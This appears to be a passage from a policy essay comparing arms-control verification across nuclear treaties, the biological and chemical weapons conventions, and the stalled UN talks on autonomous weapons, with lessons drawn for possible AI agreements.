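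Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, and their hosts removed its nose cone and showed them the warheads under covers, so that they could count the warheads without seeing their design. The countries also gave each missile and bomber a unique number and told each other when one moved between bases.

Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles, and inspectors checked ten randomly chosen missiles a year. They would have a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and an 88% chance within two. If the country had 400 missiles and put two extra warheads on each of the 40 overloaded ones, it would gain only 80 warheads, about 5% of the limit, and few governments would risk the treaty for that.

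Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more, because bombers at their bases normally had no nuclear weapons on board. Neither side seemed very worried about this undercount, perhaps because bombers take hours to reach their targets.

Both governments gained from these rules. Russia could stay equal to a much richer rival without outspending it, and the United States learned far more about Russian forces than satellites alone could show. Each could plan against the weapons the other actually had instead of overestimating them. American and Russian inspectors made more than 300 visits, which continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

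### How the limits ended

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. He wanted defences against a small attack by a country such as North Korea or Iran, and said that the treaty belonged to a time when Russia was an enemy. Russia called the decision a mistake and abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never taken effect.

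The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty seemed to do little harm at the time, and the United States and Russia had just agreed on a new treaty to reduce their warheads. But in 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences and cited the withdrawal as the reason for them. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but the ABM Treaty had aimed to prevent this kind of response.

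The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile, using a version of the launcher that Russia had complained about.

New START broke down in stages. The pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, arguing that the United States could not help Ukraine defeat Russia and still expect to inspect Russian nuclear bases. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits, but it stopped sharing the data needed to check them. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and then withheld much of its own data.

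The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year, but the two governments made no agreement to do so.

Of these three endings, only the INF withdrawal followed an accusation that the other side had broken a central limit. Bush left the ABM Treaty because he wanted missile defenses that it forbade, much as Japan had left the naval treaty because it wanted a bigger fleet. Russia stopped New START inspections because of the war in Ukraine rather than a dispute over warhead counts. Better verification could not have saved an agreement that one side no longer wanted.

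### Equal strength or a change of politics?

Rough parity might explain why the superpowers could agree in 1972 but not in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Countries with similar arsenals can settle on equal limits, which avoids some of the bargaining over terms. Fearon thought scholars had neglected that bargaining. Soviet leaders were also more willing to accept a freeze once they had caught up.

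The naval treaty gave Japan only three-fifths of the American tonnage, yet it lasted until the end of 1936. The 1972 freeze left the United States with fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, and the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In all three cases, the country that seemed to get the worse terms could expect to be worse off without a deal. Parity did not guarantee that an agreement would last. Russia suspended New START when it and the United States had similar numbers of deployed warheads.

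Political change explains the inspections better. The 1972 agreements didn't depend on it, because satellites could monitor compliance without a country's permission. Inspectors needed permission to enter, and the superpowers accepted them on a large scale only after Gorbachev came to power. His government also gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar, which its predecessors had defended.

Even before Gorbachev, the Soviet Union was willing to accept some inspections. In the 1962 and 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, it offered two or three a year, but the United States wanted at least seven. The later inspections also continued through periods of hostility, including the six years after Russia annexed Crimea. Better relations were probably necessary to start intrusive inspections, but the two countries could continue them as relations worsened, up to a point.

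These explanations are hard to separate because there were so few agreements, most of them between the same two countries. Gorbachev came to power after the Soviet Union had reached parity, so nobody can know what he would have accepted from a much weaker position.

### Why China stays out

Trump has wanted China in a new agreement since his first term. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On*. Chinese officials say the two larger powers should make substantial cuts first.

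This is a reasonable objection to most of the obvious deals. A freeze at current levels would leave China with about one warhead for every eight American ones, a much worse ratio than the 5:3 that Japan came to resent. China's smaller force also depends more on secrecy to survive, so inspections would put more of it at risk. But China has not said how far the others must cut before it will negotiate, and it has been adding about 100 warheads a year, which would bring it to 1,000 by 2030.

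Three countries also find it harder than two to agree on what equality means. Suppose the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, because it might have to fight both, while Russia insisted on as many as the United States. Both demands could be met only if China had none.

At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no deadline or negotiating format and did not commit to a new treaty, according to Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit*. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's declaration, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reported.

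Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* (2026) argues that critics underrate the meeting, because the three powers had never discussed nuclear weapons together at this level and China has now agreed to join a dialogue. That is a real change, but "brake" overstates it, because none of the three has to build fewer weapons.

Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the original statement with helping to prepare the ground for the INF Treaty two years later. In 1985, however, American and Soviet negotiators were already discussing specific limits, and Reagan had proposed in 1981 to eliminate the main intermediate-range missiles. The United States, China and Russia are not negotiating any comparable proposal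 today.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, and China voluntarily gave the United States notice of two tests, in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious step would be for all three to observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept because it is unlikely to reach 700, but without verification the United States and Russia could soon start to doubt each other's numbers.

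Even modest talks could be short-lived. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China later suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

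## What do the biological and chemical weapons bans show?

Biology and chemistry are closer to AI than nuclear technology is, because ordinary industry uses much of the same knowledge and equipment as a weapons programme. Few civilians handle the materials that nuclear inspectors count, but a fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and some pesticide ingredients can also be used to make nerve gas. Governments have banned both kinds of weapon outright, but only the chemical ban has inspectors.

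### A ban that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It has 189 members (The Washington Times, 2025). They may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Whether a laboratory may keep anthrax therefore depends mainly on the purpose, and testing a vaccine is allowed. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

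The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention left out inspections on purpose. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, and the United States expected to lose little if others cheated. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, without waiting for other countries. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The negotiators also dropped a provision in a British draft that would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks.

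Nobody knew how to inspect for biological weapons. The IAEA can count plutonium because it is hard to make and doesn't multiply. Bacteria that double every hour increase a million-fold in 20 hours, so a state could destroy all but a vial of its stock before an inspection and regrow the rest afterward.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped write the convention, then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. It employed about 30,000 people, and the whole programme, including military laboratories, may have employed 60,000. Its scientists bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics. They also worked on smallpox as a weapon, although the Soviet Union had been a leading supporter of the campaign to eradicate the disease. According to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's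 deputy head, one plant in Kazakhstan could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans also had a secret biological weapons programme. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites, found them disused or converted, and concluded that the United States had stopped. He had reason to present his motives favourably, and Soviet generals may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did. But if many of his colleagues shared his belief, an earlier visit might have weakened the case for the Soviet programme.

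### Sixty-six deaths in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but it had no right to send anyone to investigate. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the meat story plausible.

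In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip stretching about 4 kilometres downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the secret police showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

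The investigation required no advanced technology. If the Soviet Union had let investigators in, they could probably have solved the case in 1979 with a list of the dead, a map and a weather report.

The outbreak had aroused suspicion, but defectors revealed the size of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. Their hosts denied everything, but a junior scientist at one institute accidentally revealed that it was working on smallpox. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described the rest of the programme.

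Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme that year, and Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, partly because Russia would not open its military laboratories. The American government says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Is weak verification better than none?

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added some checks on compliance. Each country would have declared its most relevant laboratories and factories, including those working on defences against biological weapons. A new international organisation would have made a limited number of visits, some to randomly chosen sites, and investigated serious suspicions of violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no rewording would make it acceptable.

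American officials argued that the visits would rarely catch a cheat, and might create false confidence and cast suspicion on honest laboratories. Suppose, hypothetically, that countries declare 1,000 sites, five of which secretly serve a weapons programme. If visits raise suspicion at two of those five and at 3% of the innocent sites, or about 30, then all but two of the roughly 32 suspicious sites would be innocent.

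The other American objection was that inspections could expose secrets. A drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbes or the method for growing it, and an inspector could carry a strain out on a swab. In 1994 Russian experts visited two Pfizer sites under the agreement with Yeltsin, which helped turn the drug industry against inspections. The government also worried that visits to its defence laboratories would reveal which germs the country could not protect itself against.

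Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not have to prove any country innocent. A country with a secret programme would have to either declare its laboratories and risk a visit, or hide them and look guilty if a defector or satellite exposed one. Refusing to admit inspectors would also count as evidence, as Baker and colleagues suggest it could under an AI agreement. Britain and several other countries had tested visits at drug and vaccine plants and thought companies could protect their secrets. The weakness that the United States complained about was also partly the result of American negotiators pushing to limit the visits.

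Inspectors can find a biological weapons programme, as they had recently done in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes, and in 1995 it admitted that it had made biological weapons. But these inspectors had four years and the Security Council's authority to go almost anywhere. The protocol's inspectors would have had a few days at a site, and its owners could have kept parts of it closed.

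The Americans were probably right that the protocol would have caught few cheats. The argument that clean inspections would create false confidence is weaker. If a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating, and visits would catch a cheat one time in five, a clean report should lower its estimate only to about 8%. Governments can still relax more than the evidence justifies, and Iraq's clean nuclear record before 1991 had reassured people who should have known better. But the alternative in 2001 was no inspections at all, and the United States did not propose a stronger international inspection system to replace the draft.

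The secrecy hurt the United States as well. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the American government had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada, to see how easily terrorists could build one, and had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said all this was defensive, and it may have been, but other countries had no way to check.

### Another working group

Since 2001 the members have mainly relied on voluntary annual reports about their laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants. CBW Events (2025), a service that reports on the talks, counted a record 117 such reports in 2025, which means more than a third of the members had sent none. Nobody checks the reports.

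In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised other members to use the political opening instead of puzzling over the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* noted that neither the White House nor the State Department had published a plan. AI might help to spot odd patterns in trade records or scientific papers, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

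In 2022, the convention's members set up a working group to agree on ways to strengthen it. The group's proposals would create one body to advise on new science and another to help poorer members with peaceful biology. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally. But the group works by consensus, and no part is final until every member accepts the whole text.

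Export controls remain among the hardest issues to settle. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some members want easier access to materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that could help someone make a weapon. Delegates also disagree about how much the new bodies should rely on consensus. Russia and Iran have raised objections in several sessions. In August the American delegation questioned wording about whether verification could be "legally binding", so Trump's speech has not obviously changed its position.

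On verification, the members agree only that their next review conference, in 2027, should set up another working group to discuss it, CBW Events reported in February. That would be 26 years after the protocol failed. The present group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the conference that created the group, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without a deal.

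Outside the convention, the UN secretary-general can still send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack, under rules that date from 1989 and 1990. In October, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked for a review of those rules, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). Rules that old may well need updating, but reopening them would also give any government that dislikes such investigations a chance to weaken them.

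### Lists, declarations and visits

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997. Members must destroy their chemical weapons and may not make new ones (Chemistry World, *World’s declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job*). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs the treaty's inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so chlorine is legal for treating a swimming pool but not for use in a bomb. The drafters chose this broad definition to avoid repeating the mistake of an 1899 ban, which covered only shells filled with poison gas. In the First World War, Germany released its gas from canisters instead (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*).

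Inspectors can't examine every chemical, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules:

| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection, and may not trade with non-members |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Modest | Firms declare amounts above a threshold, inspectors visit the larger plants, and members may not trade with non-members |
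| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Very large, for example in plastics | Firms declare production above 30 tonnes a year, inspectors may visit plants that make over 200 tonnes, and non-members must promise peaceful use before they can buy |

Factories that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals must also declare themselves, because some could switch to making weapons.

Each company reports to its own government, which passes the figures to The Hague. Inspectors then visit a selection of plants, usually with two to five days' notice. They compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs that it has made any Schedule 1 chemicals. They may analyse samples with an instrument set to show only whether chemicals relevant to the treaty are present, without revealing the rest of a company's formula. Engineers hope to build something similar to check AI chips.

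Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 241 industry inspections a year, and nearly 5,000 plants were open to inspection. The average plant could therefore expect a visit about once every 20 years, although inspectors visit riskier plants more often. Inspections at this rate would not catch many careful cheats, but they make it harder to hide weapons production in an ordinary commercial factory.

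### Why did chemical companies help?

In the 1980s, Western companies had sold Iraq equipment and ingredients that it used to make poison gas, and the chemical industry wanted to repair its reputation. It also expected governments to regulate it anyway. Companies preferred helping to write one set of rules over facing different export controls in every country. Their representatives advised the negotiators, and some companies opened their factories for practice inspections.

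The limits on trade gave them another reason. When the US Senate was deciding whether to approve the convention in 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. Because the treaty made staying out expensive, companies that might have lobbied against inspections lobbied for them.

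Inspections also threatened chemical companies less than drug companies, because many of the listed chemicals are bulk goods that firms have made in much the same way for decades. AI companies are more like drug companies, since an inspector could copy their most valuable asset, the model.

### Seventy-two thousand tonnes

On 7 July 2023 the inspectors confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons (OPCW, 2023). They had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, and both took much longer than the ten years the treaty originally allowed. Burning or neutralising old nerve gas safely is slow and expensive, and neither country seemed to be using the delay to keep its weapons.

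The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated a larger stockpile of weapons of mass destruction under inspection than any other treaty. But inspectors could confirm only the destruction of weapons that governments had declared, and some countries probably keep secret reserves, as *This is Beirut* reported.

### Syria and Novichok

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed. But investigators from the UN and the OPCW found that, after joining, Syrian government forces used chlorine several times, and sarin in April 2017 in Khan Shaykhun, where more than 80 people died.

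That November Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end the joint investigation. In response, the convention's members voted to let the OPCW itself identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Syrian leaders faced few other penalties under the treaty. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors in, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to the old programme.

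Fear of American bombing led Assad to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and hand over most of his stockpile, but it did not stop him from using what he had kept. Scharre and Lamberth write that he used gas on his own people without fear of retribution. His victims certainly could not retaliate with gas, but American missiles struck a Syrian air base three days after the gas attack on Khan Shaykhun.

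In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. The Skripals survived, but a woman whose partner had found the discarded perfume bottle that held the poison later died. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. In 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok-type agent.

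OPCW laboratories identified the poison in both cases. Factory inspections could not have prevented either attack, because a system built to find tonnes of nerve gas will not find an amount that fits in a perfume bottle. No type of Novichok was on the lists until members added several in 2019, although using any of it as a weapon was already illegal.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

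The convention has a stronger tool, the "challenge inspection", which any member may demand for any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country may not refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, not even Britain after the Salisbury poisoning. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence to tell the inspectors where to look. The accused country could cover equipment, restrict access to some rooms and keep the inspectors outside for several days, which is long enough to clean a small laboratory. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and the accused could cite the report in its defence. The accused might also demand an inspection in return.

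The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter some governments. But no country has requested one in almost 30 years, so a government with something to hide may reasonably doubt that anyone will.

### Which difference mattered?

The chemical ban has a better record of verified disarmament, but the biological ban appears to have a better record on use. No state has clearly used biological weapons in war since 1975, although many people suspect that Rhodesia did in the late 1970s. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after it joined the CWC. Inspections therefore can't fully explain why governments do or don't use a banned weapon.

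Military value probably explains part of it. An army can see the effect of gas the same day, while a disease takes days to appear and may spread to the attacker's own side. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to control it. But governments can judge the same weapon quite differently. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were nearly useless, while Soviet leaders employed tens of thousands of people to make them.

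Political timing mattered too, but it can't explain why the two bans differ. The Soviet Union accepted the idea of challenge inspections for chemical weapons in 1987, under Gorbachev, and the end of the Cold War made the CWC possible. Yet the biological protocol failed after the Cold War, when most of the same governments had already accepted chemical inspections.

Two other differences are more promising explanations. Making chemical weapons for an army takes tonnes of material and usually a sizeable plant, so inspectors have more to find. The chemical industry also supported inspections, while the American drug industry opposed the kind that the protocol proposed. The two cases can't show which difference mattered more, because both differences have the same cause. Inspectors can check bulk chemicals without learning much that a competitor would pay for, so the visits are useful to governments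 and tolerable to companies. In biology, a visit thorough enough to convince a rival government could also reveal a company's main product.

The two cases also cannot show how much the inspectors achieved by themselves, because governments that already want to give up a weapon are also the most willing to admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had agreed in 1990, before the CWC existed, to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Inspectors gave each of them proof that the other was doing so, which may have kept the destruction going through later disputes. In Syria, where the government joined under threat, inspectors supervised the destruction of the weapons it declared but could not stop it from using others it had hidden.

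## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Washington and Moscow both supported the treaties that banned biological and chemical weapons. Most countries now want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia do not, and either can block one in the forum where the talks take place. In November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the forum gave its experts two more years to write a text and left open whether it will be legally binding.

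### The same forum banned blinding lasers

The forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 members. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the countries that accept it. Members decide by consensus, so nothing passes if a single one objects.

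In 1995 they nevertheless banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had deployed them widely. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the US Army was developing another. The United States at first opposed a ban, then changed its mind. It has joined the protocol, as have Russia and China. Membership stood at 111 in May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

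The consensus rule therefore can't fully explain why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. The laser ban succeeded partly because armies had to give up so little. They kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs and damage enemy sensors, and lost only a weapon with one horrible effect that few officers wanted to defend. Giving up autonomy would be a much bigger concession. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told AFP that autonomy can go into any type of weapon, including a missile or a bomb (HeadTopics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*).

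### Twelve years of talks

CCW members held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By the review conference of December 2021, most members wanted to negotiate new rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing those negotiations. The conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022. An American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct got little support.

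In 2023 the members agreed on wording that both camps could accept, asking the experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty could treat the result as a first draft, and opponents as a list of good practices. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a text and revised it across 30 days of formal meetings in three years.

Support for turning this text into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said it was good enough to start negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later, 76 countries said so, including 70 CCW members, just over half the membership (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

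The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It says that people must exercise judgment and control over autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war, and that people always remain responsible for an attack. Armed forces should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

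Changes made in the final week weakened the report. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable and explainable. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC made a more basic criticism, that the experts had restated general principles of the law of war without agreeing on which autonomous weapons to prohibit.

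### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The report contains a definition, which the talks had previously lacked. The definition covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. It excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and the timing.

The word "identify" was controversial. The chair's 2025 text referred only to selecting and engaging targets, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* calls the choice of functions one of the most debated issues of that September's session. A weapon must perform every function in the definition to fall under it, so each added function excludes some weapons. If an analyst marks all the vehicles in an enemy column as targets and a drone picks which ones to hit, the drone selects and engages targets, but its owner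 could argue that the definition doesn't cover it because a human identified them.

Governments argue about definitions because they know which of their own weapons each one would cover. A broad definition would include the automated missile defences on many warships, which even the ICRC does not want to ban, while a narrow one could cover almost nothing. In 2022 China proposed to prohibit only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those that are lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all these traits, so China would have given up very little by banning it.

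In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the definition workable and warned against weakening it. The American delegate also welcomed it. But a definition only determines which weapons the rules cover, and opponents of a ban may accept one because they are confident that no strict rules will follow.

### Who wants what?

According to 日本時事新聞, the United States argued in a paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them well. It preferred a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it.

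Russia agrees that existing law is enough. Its delegate went further at a preparatory meeting in September, saying that states should decide for themselves how humans control these weapons, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also said he saw no convincing argument for preventive bans.

China's position is less clear. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted it among 40 countries that wanted new law, but China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, which would still let it develop and stockpile them. In September 2026 its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. The delegate did not say whether the rules should be binding.

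European governments are divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing immediate negotiations on a binding protocol. Switzerland also wants binding rules but would combine them with political commitments. France said it could support negotiations, though it recognised that others could not. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not call for a treaty.

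The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. As an example of the danger, Gisel told AFP that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates an autonomous weapon but before it fires, and the weapon may not detect this.

This example is also a good test of the American argument. The law already forbids attacking a soldier who has surrendered. A careful commander would conclude that he may not use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender where people are likely to surrender, but a less careful one might decide that the risk was small. The United States is right that the law applies to both, but without a more specific rule each military judges its own weapons, and nobody learns how strict it was until something goes wrong. A treaty could settle some of these cases in advance, but it would need fairly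 broad rules, which might forbid some attacks that a more precise weapon could have carried out with less harm to civilians.

### 163 votes in New York

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft calling on CCW members to begin negotiating an instrument, with 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

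The vote shows how isolated the opponents are, but it overstates support for a strict treaty. The resolution is not binding, and many of its supporters do not belong to the CCW. When CCW members met in November, nearly 100 countries favoured negotiations on a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Only seven had signed the proposal for a protocol within a year. Some of the 163 supporters might never ratify a treaty that limited weapons they hoped to buy.

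### What the November conference decided

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals for the experts' next mandate. 日本時事新聞 compares them with what the members adopted:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the members' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
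| Compromise in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the members' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | An instrument "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the members' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

Under the adopted mandate, the experts must write the instrument by consensus. It should set out which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and how to put them into practice. The experts will also consider whether the law needs further development. Their 2028 report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session is scheduled for 1–5 March 2027.

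This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself instead of a list of things it might contain. The conference also endorsed the list from September. But the new mandate doesn't include the word "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word, and members agreed on "develop" instead.

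At the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. The members never adopted an agenda and could not review how well countries were following the existing protocols. HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* describes delegates huddled around Russia's representative late on Friday, pointing at amended wording on their screens. The talks ended at about 4.45 on Saturday morning.

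Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

While delegates were arguing in Geneva, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the American account, they agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. The American government apparently accepted this principle as long as it wasn't legally binding.

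### One objection is enough

Consensus among 128 countries would be difficult even if no country were determined to prevent it. If each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, the text would have only a 28% chance of passing. In practice, most objections come from the same few governments.

Every member has a veto, but it is most useful to those that would be happy with no agreement. Austria could have blocked the weak mandate in November, but that would have left the talks with no mandate at all, which Russia could have accepted more easily than Austria could. In September, Panama had suggested a milder protest, saying that the experts should meet for no more than five days a year if they were only going to repeat the old discussions.

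The United States resists a protocol on autonomous weapons even though it would bind only the countries that accept it. A treaty would still cause the United States some trouble if it stayed out. Allies that joined might refuse to take part in operations that used the banned weapons. The treaty on cluster munitions has a clause that lets its members fight alongside countries that still use them. A ban would also stigmatize the weapons, which could worry the companies that make them. India said in September that it wanted to avoid "stigmatization" of the technology.

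The veto's one real advantage is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. Cleobury warned in his RSIS paper that if the talks moved to a forum without a veto, such as the General Assembly, the key states would probably not join the resulting treaty. The consensus rule will apply again in 2028, when the experts have to agree on whether to recommend a binding protocol. If they recommend one, the members still have to adopt it, and it cannot take effect until 20 countries have accepted it.

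### Leaving Geneva

Campaigners have twice turned from the CCW to negotiations elsewhere and secured a treaty. In 1996, CCW members tightened their rules on landmines without banning them. Canada then invited willing governments to sign a ban the following year on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States had asked for an exception for Korea, where mines help to defend the border with the North, but the other countries refused. Under a consensus rule, they would have had to accept the exception or end the talks without a treaty. A similar effort led by Norway produced a ban in 2008 on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

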